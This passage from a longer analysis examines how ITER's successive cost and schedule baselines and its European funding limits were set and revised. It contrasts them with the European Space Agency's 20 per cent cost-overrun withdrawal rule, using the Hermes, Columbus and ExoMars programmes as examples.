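| Cash to the ITER Organization | 945 | 1,475 | 56% |
| **European contribution to construction** | **2,680** | **6,603** | **146%** |
| Agency running costs and other activities | not included | 650 | – |
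| **Total** | **2,680** | **7,253** | – |

The like-for-like increase is from 2.7 to 6.6 billion euros. Reports of a rise to 7.2 billion also include the agency's own costs and some related fusion work, such as a joint programme with Japan.

Components account for 86 per cent of that increase. ITER credits them at agreed values, so its own accounts would not show this growth unless the members agreed on new values.

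The Commission called the new figures the best attainable estimates and expected no major change in the short term. But it warned that costs could rise again later, for example when workers started to assemble many thousands of parts from seven members.

### Europe refuses a schedule

The ITER Council settled the baseline's scope in June 2008, according to Motojima's *New Status of ITER Project*. In September 2009 the ITER Organization proposed a schedule under which the reactor would start operating by the end of 2018.

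Euratom refused to adopt the proposed schedule when the Council met that November, because the Commission considered it too risky and too expensive, particularly for Europe, which had to deliver major components early. No other member supported Euratom, and the others criticized its refusal. But the decision had to be unanimous, so the ITER Organization and the domestic agencies worked out a new schedule with a start in November 2019.

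The veto gave Europe almost an extra year but did not reduce what it owed, because every party had promised to deliver its components whatever they cost. Without a baseline, Euratom would still have had to supply the same buildings and magnets, but with no agreed date.

An assessment of Fusion for Energy called for radical changes to its organisation and culture, and its director resigned in January 2010. In February ITER's members agreed to replace the project's top managers.

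The Commission wanted EU governments to agree on a funding plan before the ITER Council met in June. In May, research ministers repeated their support for the project but could not agree on a detailed plan, and set up a task force to find one by the summer, according to EurActiv's *Funding crisis for nuclear fusion project ITER*. In June the ITER Council put off its decision until the last week of July.

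### A European ceiling of 6.6 billion euros

On 12 July, EU ministers authorised the Commission to accept a baseline that assumed a European contribution of 6.6 billion euros between 2007 and 2020, according to Agence Europe's *Commission proposes plan for refinancing ITER* (2010). Greens/EFA complained in *Funding gap for nuclear fusion puts important EU 2020 projects at risk* (2010) that the decision went through a meeting of agriculture ministers without debate. The Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on the reformed ITER project* (2018) later referred to the sum, which was in 2008 prices, as a limit.

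How strict the 6.6 billion limit was depends on what it had to cover. Agence Europe reported it as a cut of about 9 per cent from the 7.2 billion that Fusion for Energy had requested. But Fusion for Energy had estimated construction alone at 6.6 billion, so if its running costs and other activities did not count towards the limit, ministers had approved its estimate without a cut.

In either case the limit included no money for contingencies. The Commission had proposed another 663 million euros for them, about 10 per cent, but ministers left it out, as the European Court of Auditors noted in an opinion summarised by the European Parliament. CERN's member states had also left out contingency money when they approved the LHC budget in 1996.

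The limit also applied only within the European Union. It could restrain the Commission and Fusion for Energy, but it did not change what Euratom owed under the Agreement. If the European contribution eventually cost 7.5 billion euros, Euratom would still have to deliver it, and EU governments would have to raise the limit or persuade the other members to accept simpler components or later delivery. The limit also covered spending only up to 2020, so a delay could push some of the cost past that date.

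### The baseline of 28 July 2010

The ITER Council held an extraordinary meeting at Cadarache on 28 July and unanimously approved the baseline. The reactor was to produce its first plasma, the very hot gas in which fusion takes place, in November 2019. In March 2027 it would start using deuterium and tritium, the forms of hydrogen it needs to reach full power. The Council also appointed Osamu Motojima as Director-General in place of Kaname Ikeda, who had wanted to resign once the baseline was in place.

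The members approved a total cost "with a capping to foster cost containment", according to the ITER Organization's *Extraordinary ITER Council approves the project baseline* (2010). The cap was 4.7 million IUA. In a staff seminar reported in *Money talks* (Dulon, 2011), Hans Spoor, ITER's head of finance, converted this to 7.3 billion euros at the 2010 rate. The Agreement requires a unanimous vote on the total budget, so any one member could block an increase in the cap.

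Newspapers gave a figure about twice as high. AFP's *States agree new funding, schedule for nuclear fusion plan* (2010) put the overall cost at around 15 billion euros. A newsletter item, *ITER Council Approves New Project Baseline; Names New Director* (2010), gave the same total, with shares of 6.6 billion for the European Union and about 1.4 billion for each of the other six members.

If Europe's 6.6 billion is five-elevenths of the cost, the whole comes to 14.5 billion, which is close to that total. This assumes that everyone else's costs rose as fast as Europe's. A member with lower wages or simpler parts to make might have paid much less. The Commission had warned in May that any estimate of Europe's share of the real total would be hard to justify.

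The figure of 7.3 billion euros has the opposite problem, because it values components at their agreed prices rather than at what members spend on them. Europe's agreed 45 per cent share of this capped total is about 3.3 billion euros, but Europe expected to spend 6.6 billion, or roughly two euros for every euro of credit it received from ITER.

The cap was only about a quarter higher than the 2001 estimate of 5.9 billion, and less than a quarter higher after adjusting for inflation between 2008 and 2010. But Europe's own costs had more than doubled. A government that judged the project by ITER's official total would have badly underestimated the overrun.

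The baseline came after many of the commitments it was supposed to govern. The ITER Organization reports that by June 2010 it and the domestic agencies had concluded about 60 per cent of the agreements under which members supply components.

### Finding the money

After the Council's vote, each member still had to decide separately how to pay for its share of the components. At the LHC, by contrast, a single Council decided both what the machine could cost and what member states would contribute to the laboratory.

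Euratom voted for the baseline before it knew where its own money would come from. Fusion for Energy needed about 2.1 billion euros for new contracts in 2012 and 2013, but the EU's long-term budget had set aside about 700 million, leaving a gap of 1.4 billion. The Commission could therefore support the baseline only ad referendum, meaning that the European Parliament and EU governments still had to agree to the funding.

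In May the Commission had argued against borrowing to fill the gap. CERN had borrowed from the European Investment Bank to finish the LHC, but ITER had no income to repay a loan. The Commission also argued against taking so much money from other EU programmes. It preferred that member states either pay extra contributions or raise the ceilings of the EU budget. Under both options, it wanted them to promise to pay for future overruns too, with some mechanism to cap the cost.

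On 20 July the European Commission nevertheless proposed to take 460 million euros from the EU's research programme over two years, so that, as at CERN, money for other research would cover part of the overrun. Another 400 million would come from unused funds elsewhere in the budget, and the Commission would name a source for the remaining 540 million later. That sum, more than a third of the gap, still had no identified source when the ITER Council approved the baseline on 28 July.

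Rebecca Harms, who led the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, thought the EU should have reconsidered the whole project. She said the decision of 12 July showed an "inability to reconsider past decisions" and pointed out that the estimated cost had tripled before the main construction had begun.

Euratom expected to spend about 1.3 billion euros on ITER by the end of 2011, out of a total of 5.9 billion excluding France's share. Because most of the money was still unspent, stopping in 2010 could have saved a much larger part of the cost than cancelling the LHC would have in 2001. The CERN Council had the authority to stop the LHC, but Euratom had no right to leave ITER and could have ended its obligations only by persuading all six of its partners to close the project.

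## ITER's 2016 and 2024 baselines

The baseline that the ITER Council approved in 2010 set first plasma for November 2019, and in 2016 the Council moved that date to 2025, according to NEI Magazine. In June 2024 the ITER Organization proposed a third baseline, under which research would begin in 2034.

The project has followed that third baseline ever since, but the Council had not publicly reported approving the baseline's cost as of June 2026.

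### What the 2016 baseline counted as a start

Under the 2016 baseline, first plasma was to be a low-power test. The reactor's magnets would not reach full energy until 2033, eight years after the official start, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Fusion nucléaire* (2026).

First plasma was a convenient target because ministers could easily explain it to parliaments, but it was a poor guide to when scientists would get useful results. Managers could have met the 2025 date with a minimally equipped machine and still been years late with every later stage.

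### Cracked pipes and warped steel

ITER is a tokamak, a machine that uses magnets to hold plasma inside a doughnut-shaped chamber. The chamber, or vacuum vessel, consists of nine steel sectors that workers must weld together on site. South Korea made four and Europe made five. The magnets work only at very low temperatures, so a thermal shield between them and the vessel protects them from heat.

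Both the shield and the vessel were faulty. In late 2021, helium tests revealed a leak in the shield's cooling pipes, according to Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* (2026). Stress from bending and welding, together with chlorine left on the pipes by the silver-plating process, had caused cracks of up to 2.2 millimetres. ITER decided to replace about 23 kilometres of pipe with new pipe that had no silver plating.

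The vessel sectors had warped during welding. NEI Magazine reports gaps and misalignments of up to two centimetres along the edges where the sectors meet. Technicians had to build up the edges with new metal and machine them back into shape. They had already lowered one sector into the assembly pit with its shield and magnets attached, so they had to lift it out and take it apart.

France's nuclear safety regulator also halted assembly, and the pandemic had already delayed work. Pietro Barabaschi, who became Director-General in October 2022, began to reform project management, quality control and reporting, and to prepare a new baseline.

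The designers chose to line the inside of the vessel with tungsten instead of the beryllium they had planned, a large change that was not a repair. NEI Magazine reports that the switch added substantial costs immediately but should save money later, because tungsten will better withstand early tests at high power.

### The proposal of June 2024

ITER's managers dropped the early low-power test as a target. Under the new plan, the reactor starts later but with much more of its equipment installed. According to ITER's *Updated baseline presented* (2024), the managers wanted to minimize the delay to serious research and reduce technical and licensing risks.

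The plan allows more time for commissioning, the testing of all the systems together. Engineers will also cool some magnet coils to minus 269 °C before installing them, according to ITER's *Support for baseline approach* (2024). If a coil fails, they can repair it in a workshop instead of dismantling the reactor to reach it. This seems a sensible use of time after the experience with the thermal shield.

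Research would start in 2034 with ordinary hydrogen, and fusion between deuterium nuclei would follow in 2035. The magnets would reach full energy in 2036. The reactor would start using deuterium and tritium in 2039.

The length of the delay depends on the milestone. It is nine years from the planned first plasma in 2025 to the start of research in 2034, but full magnetic energy slips three years, from 2033 to 2036. The three-year figure is the fairer measure of how much longer scientists must wait for a reactor with fully powered magnets, while the nine-year figure better reflects how badly the project missed the date that governments had announced.

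### How much more it will cost

Press reports put the additional cost at about 5 billion euros. Sözcü, for example, attributes this cost to the delay caused by technical problems and defective components. NEI Magazine, citing the European Court of Auditors, reports an extra 4.2 billion euros from the European Union alone.

These two figures can't measure the same thing. Europe pays about 45 per cent of the construction cost, so its share of a 5 billion increase would be about 2.3 billion, not 4.2 billion. Europe's figure may include its own agency's running costs or more years of spending, or it may use later prices. A similar gap appeared in 2010, when ITER's official total counted components at agreed values and Europe counted what it expected to pay for them.

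The increase also combines costs that a funder would want to see separately. Repairing warped steel is an overrun by any definition. The switch to tungsten is a change of scope, and the extra testing is partly a precaution against further faults. NEI Magazine also lists inflation as a cause, but member states that index their budgets would not count it as an overrun.

| Baseline | Status | First operation | Later milestones | Cost | Price basis |
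|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Approved unanimously in July 2010 | First plasma, November 2019 | Deuterium-tritium, March 2027 | Cap of 4.7 million IUA, or 7.3 billion euros | Agreed component values, at the 2010 conversion rate |
| 2016 | Set in 2016 | First plasma, 2025 | Full magnetic energy, 2033 | Not shown | – |
| 2024 | Proposed in June 2024; "overall approach" endorsed in November 2024 | Start of research, 2034 | Full magnetic energy, 2036; deuterium-tritium, 2039 | Increase of about 5 billion euros | Unclear |

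The 5 billion and the 7.3 billion can't be meaningfully added, because the first is an increase and the second is a total from two baselines earlier, and nothing suggests that they use the same prices or the same method of valuing components. The trade news service NucNet puts the whole project at 22 billion euros, but without a price basis that figure can't be compared with the 2010 cap.

### A working plan without an approved total

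The Council received the proposal on 19 and 20 June 2024 and postponed its decision until November so that members could study the cost and schedule. An expert panel had worked on the faults in the vessel and shield. But when the Council reconvened, it relied on the members' own analyses of the new baseline, according to ITER (2024).

In November the Council endorsed the "overall approach" of the baseline. It asked the ITER Organization and the domestic agencies to keep reducing risks and to "optimize costs", by dividing the project into phases and gates. In project management, a gate is a review that a project must pass before its next phase can start.

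The Council had also supported using the proposal as a working plan for monitoring progress in 2024, and it approved a 2025 budget that matched the proposal. Under the ITER Agreement, all seven members must consent to a total budget, but a weighted vote is enough to approve an annual one. The members could therefore fund a year's work under the new plan without all agreeing on the plan's total cost.

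Working under a provisional plan had practical advantages. The old schedule was useless, and the engineers needed a realistic one even if the seven members had not yet found the money. Demanding an immediate vote on the total cost might have led to a veto, as in 2009, when Euratom rejected the proposed schedule. But the Council had no approved total to hold the managers to, and each year of work under the provisional plan made it harder to choose a different one.

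In June 2025 the Council reviewed the phased approach. According to ITER (2025), the project would continue with Phase 1, which lasts until the end of 2028. The Council did not announce a cost for Phase 1 or for the whole project.

The Council's next two statements were about performance and included neither approval of the total cost nor terms for approving it. In November 2025 the Council noted that the project was slightly ahead of schedule and spending less than planned (ITER, 2025). In June 2026 it expressed appreciation for how the work was going under Baseline 2024 (ITER, 2026).

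The end of Phase 1 could become a control point only if the members agree that work on the next phase cannot start until all seven have approved its funding. The Council has not publicly announced such an agreement. If the end of Phase 1 is only a progress review, the project can move to the next phase while governments are still disputing the cost.

Even a strict gate would come late, since the members should have assembled the main vessel by the end of 2028. A member that left would also still owe its full contribution to construction. The gate would therefore be more useful for deciding which remaining equipment to simplify or postpone than whether to finish the reactor.

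### Members pay less cash

The Council's statement of June 2026 did not mention a serious shortage of money. Three unions of European staff described the shortage that August in a letter to Barabaschi and the head of the European delegation, published as Renouveau & Démocratie's *Staff reductions decided at the ITER Organization (IO) in July 2026* (2026). The unions were contesting redundancies, so they had reason to present the decisions in a bad light, but they gave dates and figures, many from internal messages and draft minutes.

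According to the unions' letter, several unnamed members were expected to pay less cash between 2026 and 2028. At its June meeting, the Council agreed that the ITER Organization should plan for its annual income to fall by about 170 million euros, or roughly 20 per cent, which implies a normal annual income of about 850 million euros.

The Council told Barabaschi to cut costs without delay, including by abolishing posts. He expected to cut 6 to 8 per cent of staff positions. The managers also planned to postpone work on about twenty systems and units, which would reduce cash payments by about 200 million euros by the end of 2028.

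The postponements would cover about three-fifths of the 340 million shortfall over 2027 and 2028 (170 million a year), and staff cuts and other savings would have to cover the rest. The postponed work would still have to be paid for later. The managers hoped to resume it when funding was restored, possibly before 2029, and mainly chose tasks whose postponement would not delay the start of research.

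The unions doubted that the project could restart the work so easily. They complained that ITER was dismissing people who knew the postponed systems, without successors or a handover. If they are right, ITER will have to recruit and train replacements, which will reduce the saving.

The cuts came seven months after the members had praised the project's finances. According to Renouveau & Démocratie's description of the draft minutes of the November 2025 meeting, the United States noted that the work was within cost and had not used contingency. Euratom asked the ITER Organization to disclose any unspent money and financial buffers. Evidence that a project has money to spare can make it easier for a government to pay less, though the minutes do not show that the members paid less for this reason.

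The Council's wording had also changed. In November 2024 it said all members were meeting their commitments in kind and in cash. It did not repeat the point about cash in its next three statements, and in November 2025 it praised only their in-kind contributions. This change fits the unions' account, though wording in press releases can change for many reasons.

The ITER Organization needs cash to pay assembly crews and make repairs, so members that withhold cash have considerable power over the project's pace, even without a vote on its total cost.

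The CERN Council froze money in 2001 to obtain a plan from its managers. At ITER, some members paid less than expected, and the ITER Council then had to fit the work to the money. This restrained spending, but the whole project suffered for decisions that individual governments had made, and the unions wanted action against members who were not meeting their financial obligations.

### Who has promised to keep paying

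The European Union has not settled its future contribution. Its current long-term budget runs to the end of 2027, and the unions wrote that the Commission was negotiating a substantial additional contribution to ITER as part of the next one. As in 2010, the EU, the largest payer, was supporting a new baseline before it knew where its own money would come from.

The European Commission's first plan for fusion energy commits it to keep contributing to ITER's development and operation through Fusion for Energy, according to Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană pregătește terenul pentru accelerarea dezvoltării energiei prin fuziune*. The plan also calls for two new European test facilities, which interested member states and industry would pay for together. Those states may have to choose how to split their fusion money between ITER and the new facilities.

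Russia has also said that it will stay. Vedomosti's *Лихачев* (2026) reports that Alexei Likhachev, who heads the state nuclear company Rosatom, said in November 2026 that his country had never considered leaving. He presented ITER as proof that cooperation on nuclear research can survive political changes. Rosatom supplies parts of the reactor, and his statement expresses intent without specifying how much cash Russia will pay.

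The United States continued to supply hardware. By June 2025 it had finished making and testing the sixth module of the central solenoid, the magnet at the centre of the machine, according to ITER. This completed ITER's set of major magnets. Such deliveries are good evidence that a member is still taking part, but a government can keep funding its own manufacturers while cutting its payments to the central organisation.

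### Assembly in 2025 and 2026

Meanwhile, assembly went well. In April 2025, crews installed the first of nine sector modules, each made up of a vessel sector, its piece of thermal shield and two magnet coils. They finished installing the second in June, about six weeks early. They installed the fifth in May 2026, and by early October six were in the pit.

The last vessel sector arrived from Italy on 2 October 2026, sixteen years after Europe started work on its five sectors, according to OKDIARIO's *Europa tardó 16 años en fabricar su parte de la cámara* (2026). ITER then had on site everything it needed to complete the machine's core, which does not include the equipment inside the vessel, such as the tungsten-faced wall.

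On 25 and 26 November, crews lowered the seventh of nine tokamak modules into place. ITER said the project remained ahead of Baseline 2024, and NucNet put the lead at about six months, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). ITER expected to install the last two modules by early spring 2027.

Earlier in 2026, Techniques de l'Ingénieur reported that the aim was to have all nine in place by the end of the year. The crews were therefore behind that target but still comfortably ahead of the baseline. A schedule with some slack should work this way, but a funder can learn little from a project being ahead of its baseline without knowing how much slack the planners included.

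Once the ninth module is in the pit, workers must align the sectors and weld them into one sealed chamber. Since the faults found under the previous plan were on the edges where the sectors meet, welding will test the repairs much better than lowering the modules does.

France's nuclear safety authority agreed to exempt the vacuum vessel from the French rules that implement the EU's pressure equipment directive. According to ITER, the Council expected this to save time and money. Such savings lower costs, but they do not show that the managers have become better at estimating them.

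### Honest correction or a clean slate?

There is a good case that Baseline 2024 was an honest correction. According to NEI Magazine, keeping the 2025 date would have meant operating a machine that ITER's engineers knew was defective. The managers admitted that the date was impossible, gave up a milestone of little scientific value and allowed time to test the magnets. Since then they have mostly met their commitments, which the project had repeatedly failed to do before.

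The case against it starts with two indices that the Council praised in November 2025. Both come from earned-value reporting, and both were above 1.0 for 2024 and 2025. The schedule index divides the planned cost of the work finished by the planned cost of the work due. The cost index divides the planned cost of the work finished by its actual cost.

Suppose the new baseline calls for 100 million euros of work in a year, and the crews spend 98 million to finish work budgeted at 104 million in that baseline. The schedule index is 1.04 (104/100) and the cost index is about 1.06 (104/98), so the project appears to be ahead of schedule and under budget.

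Suppose the same finished work was valued at 78 million in the old baseline. The cost index would then be about 0.80, even though the work done and the money spent are unchanged. An index above 1.0 therefore shows that managers are keeping to the new plan, but not whether that plan was good value.

The results for 2024 are weaker evidence than those for 2025. The managers presented the baseline to the Council in June 2024, when nearly half of that year's work was already done, which made it easier to write a plan that matched the year's results. Euratom's question about unused money also suggests that the new estimates may have been generous.

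By late 2026, ITER was six months ahead of its 2024 baseline, nine years behind its 2016 baseline and fifteen years behind its 2010 baseline. Sözcü put the delay at about eighteen years, measured from the project's first target in the mid-2010s. Engineers planning the next lift need the comparison with the 2024 baseline, while a parliament deciding how far to trust the 2034 date should look at the comparisons with earlier targets.

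The simplest remedy would be to publish progress against every baseline. This is easy for dates, because anyone can look up what the Council announced in 2010, but much harder for costs, because members do not have to publish what they paid for their components. Without those figures, nobody can calculate how far the reactor has exceeded the cost its members accepted in 2010.

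## The European Space Agency's 20 per cent rule

A state that joins an optional programme of the European Space Agency (ESA) agrees to share cost growth of up to 20 per cent, and may withdraw if the cost grows by more than that. ITER's members have no right to leave because of a cost overrun.

European governments agreed in 1975 to form ESA out of two older bodies, the European Space Research Organisation (ESRO) and the launcher developer ELDO. ESA's founding treaty, the United Nations' *Convention for the establishment of a European Space Agency* (1983), separates mandatory activities from optional ones. Every member pays for the mandatory activities, which include the science programme. All members must agree on the total funding for these activities over five years, and towards the end of the third year they set a new five-year total.

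Optional contributions pay for almost everything else, according to the trade newspaper SpaceNews. Optional programmes include launchers and many satellites, and only the states that take part in a programme pay for it.

The five-year total is a ceiling, which suits science fairly well because ESA can postpone a mission to stay within it. A ceiling would suit a launcher less well, because a partly built rocket is useless. The founders therefore chose a threshold for optional programmes, which lets the cost rise but allows each state to withdraw if it rises too far.

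### From declaration to annual budget

The rules for optional programmes are in Annex III of the Convention. Japan's space agency keeps an English copy, JAXA's *Annex III*.

ESA's Council can accept a programme by a majority of all member states. Member states then have three months to declare formally that they are not interested, and those that do not are counted as participants. The participating states draw up a Declaration, which sets out the programme's phases and timetable, an indicative financial envelope, each state's share, and the size and duration of the first binding commitment. A state that cannot accept these terms in time drops out.

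Each year the Council adopts a budget within the envelope by a two-thirds majority of the participating states. Each state has one vote, regardless of how much it pays. If the ten states of the invented laboratory used this rule, seven of them could pass a budget over the objections of the three largest payers.

Starting a new phase is harder, because two-thirds of the participating states must agree and together they must provide at least two-thirds of the contributions. States that pay more than a third of the cost can therefore block a new phase, even if there are too few of them to block an annual budget. If the vote fails, the states that want to continue can make their own arrangements and the others can stop, even if the cost has not grown. The same double majority can end a programme.

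Under the Convention, a state that stops paying for a programme without formally leaving it loses its vote on that programme once its arrears exceed its contribution for the current year. It keeps its vote if two-thirds of all members accept that the missed payments were beyond its control.

### What counts towards the 20 per cent

Some programmes begin with a definition phase, in which engineers work out the design in enough detail to price it properly. The participating states then reassess the cost. If it is more than 20 per cent above the indicative envelope, any state may withdraw.

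Later increases come under a second clause, which applies whenever the states have to revise the envelope for any reason other than price changes. A state may withdraw only if the cumulative overrun exceeds 20 per cent of the initial envelope, or of the revised envelope set by the reassessment. If the cost of a 1,000 million programme rises by 120 million and later by another 90 million, neither increase alone exceeds 20 per cent, but together they come to 21 per cent, so any state may withdraw.

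Cost growth is therefore not measured afresh each time the states approve a higher cost. This closes most of the loophole that rebaselining would otherwise create, but the base can still move once, after the definition phase. Suppose the original Declaration gives a cost of 1,000 million and the reassessment raises it to 1,190 million. That is 19 per cent growth, so no state may leave. If 1,190 million then becomes the base, as the wording seems to allow, the cost can reach 1,428 million, almost 43 per cent above the original figure, before any state may leave.

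Price changes do not count towards the 20 per cent threshold, because the Council handles them under a separate procedure. They can be large enough to pass it on their own. ESA's *Subscription to optional programmes at the CM25* (2025) shows that at the 2025 ministerial meeting the United Kingdom moved 63.51 million euros, in 2019 prices, from one programme to another that ESA accounts for in 2025 prices. The same money appears there as 78.00 million, or 23 per cent more.

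### A state with a 20 per cent share

A state that pays 20 per cent of a programme with an envelope of 1,000 million expects to pay 200 million. It must stay in until the cost exceeds 1,200 million, so it may have to pay up to 240 million, plus indexation, before it can leave. If the states fixed the envelope in 2019 prices and paid in 2025 prices, the 240 million would be about 295 million.

In the hypothetical laboratory, the cost forecast reached 1,150 million at the end of year five. Under ESA's rule, a state with a 20 per cent share would have owed 230 million and could not have left.

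Now suppose the forecast rises to 1,250 million. The project has spent 700 million, and managers can sign contracts for another 200 million under approved budgets. A state that leaves must still pay its share of those contracts if they belong to the current phase. It keeps the rights it has already acquired but gives up its rights in later work.

| Million | Stays | Leaves, standard terms | Leaves, stricter terms |
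|---|---|---|---|
| Already paid | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| Share of approved contracts | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Share of the remaining work | 70 | 0 | 20 |
| **Total** | **250** | **180** | **200** |

The stricter terms are optional under Annex III. When the states write the Declaration, they may agree unanimously that any state that leaves must still pay its full share of the initial envelope. This protects the remaining states from losing money they had counted on, and the departing state is excused only from paying for the overrun.

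The states that stay must consult each other, decide how to continue and report to the Council. They could split the missing share, cut the scope or look for a new partner. In the example, 350 million of work is not yet under contract, and on standard terms the remaining states would have to pay all of it instead of 280 million.

A state's withdrawal takes effect on the date the Council receives the report from the continuing states, and Annex III sets no deadline for that report. If those states take a year to agree and the Council adopts another budget in the meantime, the withdrawing state may also owe its share of the new contracts.

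### Three large programmes in 1987

In November 1987 ministers agreed to develop the Ariane 5 launcher, a crewed spaceplane called Hermes, and Columbus, Europe's contribution to an American-led space station. The Dutch treaty series, the Tractatenblad, reprints the Declarations for all three programmes in *Verdrag tot oprichting van een Europees Ruimte Agentschap* (1990). The Declarations give amounts in accounting units, ESA's bookkeeping currency at the time.

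| Million accounting units, mid-1986 prices | Initial envelope | Firm money for phase 1 | Cost 20% above the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | 3,496 | – | 4,195 |
| Hermes | 4,429 | 530 | 5,315 |
| Columbus | 3,713 | 669 | 4,456 |

Hermes and Columbus each had two phases. The states made firm commitments for the first phase, which accounted for 12 per cent of the envelope for Hermes and 18 per cent for Columbus. Before the end of 1990, the states were to review the results, check whether the programme could still meet its aims within the envelope, and vote on full development. Any state could withdraw at that point if the cost had grown by more than 20 per cent. At CERN in 2001, by contrast, managers had already placed contracts for about 70 per cent of the collider when the Council learned of the overrun.

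All three Declarations also required ESA to warn every participating state in advance of any tendency towards an overrun of the initial envelope, and to submit a special report if it thought an overrun might happen. The states would then discuss what to do before voting on the annual budget that contained the extra cost. ESA also had to send them quarterly reports detailed enough to show cost trends and the technical reasons for them.

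The 20 per cent rule did not apply to growth in the cost of preparatory work, because the new envelopes for development left that cost out. By the time ministers approved full development of Ariane 5 and Hermes in November 1987, the states had more than doubled the money for preparatory work on each, from 276 to 569 million accounting units for Ariane 5 and from 48 to 102 million for Hermes. Most of the increase came from agreeing to extend the work until the end of 1987.

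For Ariane 5, ESA could also propose extra "slices" of work, each with its own envelope. No state had to pay for a slice it had not agreed to join. This protected governments from features they did not want, but it also meant that the whole launcher could become much more expensive without any government gaining the right to leave the original programme.

### Hermes and Columbus in trouble

The estimates had risen by the time ministers met in Munich in November 1991. According to Nature's *Deciding ESA's future* (1991), ESA's Director-General, Jean-Marie Luton, wanted 14.2 per cent more for Columbus than ministers had agreed in 1987, an increase approaching the 20 per cent threshold. He wanted about 40 per cent more for Hermes, twice the threshold.

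The member states had caused some of these cost increases themselves. Nature attributed the increase for Columbus to delays, which ESA had imposed because members wanted to spend less in the early years. More than half of the increase for Hermes also came from stretching the programme. Annex III makes no exception for increases caused by such delays, so states that vote for small annual budgets can push the total cost closer to the level at which they are allowed to leave.

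Norway, which paid 0.2 per cent of the cost of Hermes, or about 15 million dollars of Luton's figure of 7,600 million, had withdrawn by February 1992. The other participants could easily replace that money, but ESA's managers worried about the signal the withdrawal sent.

Germany mattered far more, having at first paid 30 per cent of the Hermes preparatory programme. Its research minister, Heinz Riesenhuber, had said that summer that Germany might pull out, since reunification had left him with less money than his space projects needed. But ESA officials did not expect Germany to withdraw. France led Hermes, would have taken a German withdrawal as an affront, and could have retaliated against ESA projects that Germany favoured.

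A government that takes part in several programmes with the same partners cannot decide on each one in isolation. Annex III gave every participant the same right to leave, but using it carried more serious consequences for Germany than for Norway.

The ministers put off a final choice, agreeing to continue Hermes and Columbus through 1992 on a slightly reduced budget and to review their future late that year, according to a British minister's answer in Hansard's *HC Deb 21 November 1991 vol 199 cc271-2W* (1991). This was almost a year after the Declarations' deadline for deciding on full development. In November 1992 they turned Hermes into a technology programme, as ESA's *Hermes cutaway* (1998) records.

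The states gave up the Hermes spaceplane together, after paying for one more year of work. The threshold did not force that decision, but once the cost was 40 per cent over, the governments that still wanted Hermes had to consider that others might withdraw and leave them to pay.

### ExoMars and the larger rover

ESA's Mars rover, ExoMars, became more expensive because ESA decided to build a bigger rover with more instruments. Ministers had approved a fairly small venture in 2005, costing no more than 650 million euros, according to a news report, *Europe delays its ExoMars mission* (2008). The main contractor priced the new version at 1.2 billion euros, 85 per cent above the original figure.

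Italy led the Mars rover mission and refused to put in more money. In October 2008 several governments objected to the cost, and *Europe to Delay Mars Rover Mission* reported that they would not take part at the expected level. The member states then limited ESA's own spending on the mission to 1 billion euros. According to SpaceNews, managers had to make up the difference by seeking more help from outside Europe and moving work from Italy to other countries.

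ESA awards contracts to each state's companies roughly in proportion to what that state pays, so a government that reduces its contribution takes work away from its own companies. This makes leaving less attractive, because if a state saves 70 million by leaving, its companies may lose contracts worth nearly as much.

In November 2008 ministers approved the enhanced mission but left the subscription open until the end of 2009, according to ESA's *Outcome of the Ministerial Council as concerns the Science & Robotic Exploration* (2008). Talks with NASA, the American space agency, began in December, and the two agencies later agreed to run their Mars programme jointly from 2016. The Council eventually approved a subscription of 850 million euros. Thirteen of ESA's eighteen members, including Italy, took part.

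Each government in effect received a new offer and decided how much of it to buy, which gave it at least as much choice as a right to withdraw. But a new subscription can also reset the baseline. If the states measure later growth from 850 million, the 20 per cent threshold is 1,020 million, compared with 780 million if they had measured from the 2005 figure.

The cost problems returned in 2016. One spacecraft had reached orbit around Mars in October, but its lander had crashed, and the rover had not yet launched. David Parker, ESA's director of human spaceflight and robotic exploration, said completing the project would cost a little over 400 million euros. The German broadcaster DW reported that ministers agreed to go ahead.

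According to SpaceNews, part of the money for ExoMars, 100 million euros, came from within ESA, and the mandatory science programme had to absorb some of that. Because all members fund the science programme, even states that had never joined ExoMars bore a little of its cost, and a right to leave optional programmes could not have prevented this.

A programme with no overrun can also end if a large contributor withdraws. France was due to pay 30 per cent of the cost of Vega, a small launcher estimated at 370 million euros. According to the journalists Moxon and Nativi, France withdrew because it thought Vega no longer suited the market, and ESA had to drop the programme. Italy, which was paying 55 per cent, promised to continue. Vega later returned to ESA, and member states were still paying for new versions in 2025.

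### Ceilings, shortfalls and transfers

States now have several ways to limit what they pay that do not depend on the 20 per cent rule. One is to announce the most they will pay towards a cost overrun. ESA's *Subscription to optional programmes at CM22* (2022), the tables from the 2022 ministerial meeting, lists seven states that did this for a programme that supported the Ariane 5 launcher until its retirement.

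| State | Ceiling, million euros (2019 prices) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 12.82 | 40% |
| France | 9.63 | 30% |
| Belgium | 3.39 | 11% |
| Switzerland | 2.31 | 7% |
| Spain | 1.60 | 5% |
| Netherlands | 1.25 | 4% |
| Sweden | 0.89 | 3% |
| **Total** | **31.89** | **100%** |

A figure like this is easier for a finance ministry to budget for than a percentage, because the ministry knows exactly how much to set aside. The ceilings also gave ESA a clear total. If the overrun had come to 35 million euros, managers would have had to save 3 million or ask at least one government to raise its ceiling. The programme's Declaration, which governs all these commitments, would determine whether a state could have held to its ceiling if the others objected.

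States can also subscribe to less than the whole envelope at the start. The 2025 tables show an envelope of 3,773 million euros for the next period of ESA's exploration programme, but states subscribed only 2,976 million, 21 per cent less. In 2022 the shortfall was 9 per cent, and ESA identified 100 million euros of work to postpone or drop. In exploration, then, states argue about much of what they can afford before the work begins.

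ESA allows some programmes to start without full funding. Several of those in the 2022 tables needed subscriptions for 80 per cent of the envelope, and a few needed less. Subscribing states therefore have to be careful about whether they measure an overrun against the envelope or against their subscriptions. If they subscribe 800 million of a 1,000 million envelope and the cost rises to 1,200 million, the new cost is 20 per cent above the envelope but 50 per cent above their subscriptions.

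The 2025 tables also include a separate 20 per cent limit, which applies to excess funding offers rather than overruns. When states offer more than the amount requested for a programme, ESA raises the envelope automatically if the excess is no more than 20 per cent. Offers for two Earth observation programmes exceeded that limit. For one of them, InCubed, states offered 92.6 million euros against a request for 60 million, so the participants would have to consider a separate proposal. The extra money normally pays for extra work. But if the states treat the larger figure as the initial envelope, the cost at which they may leave the programme also rises.

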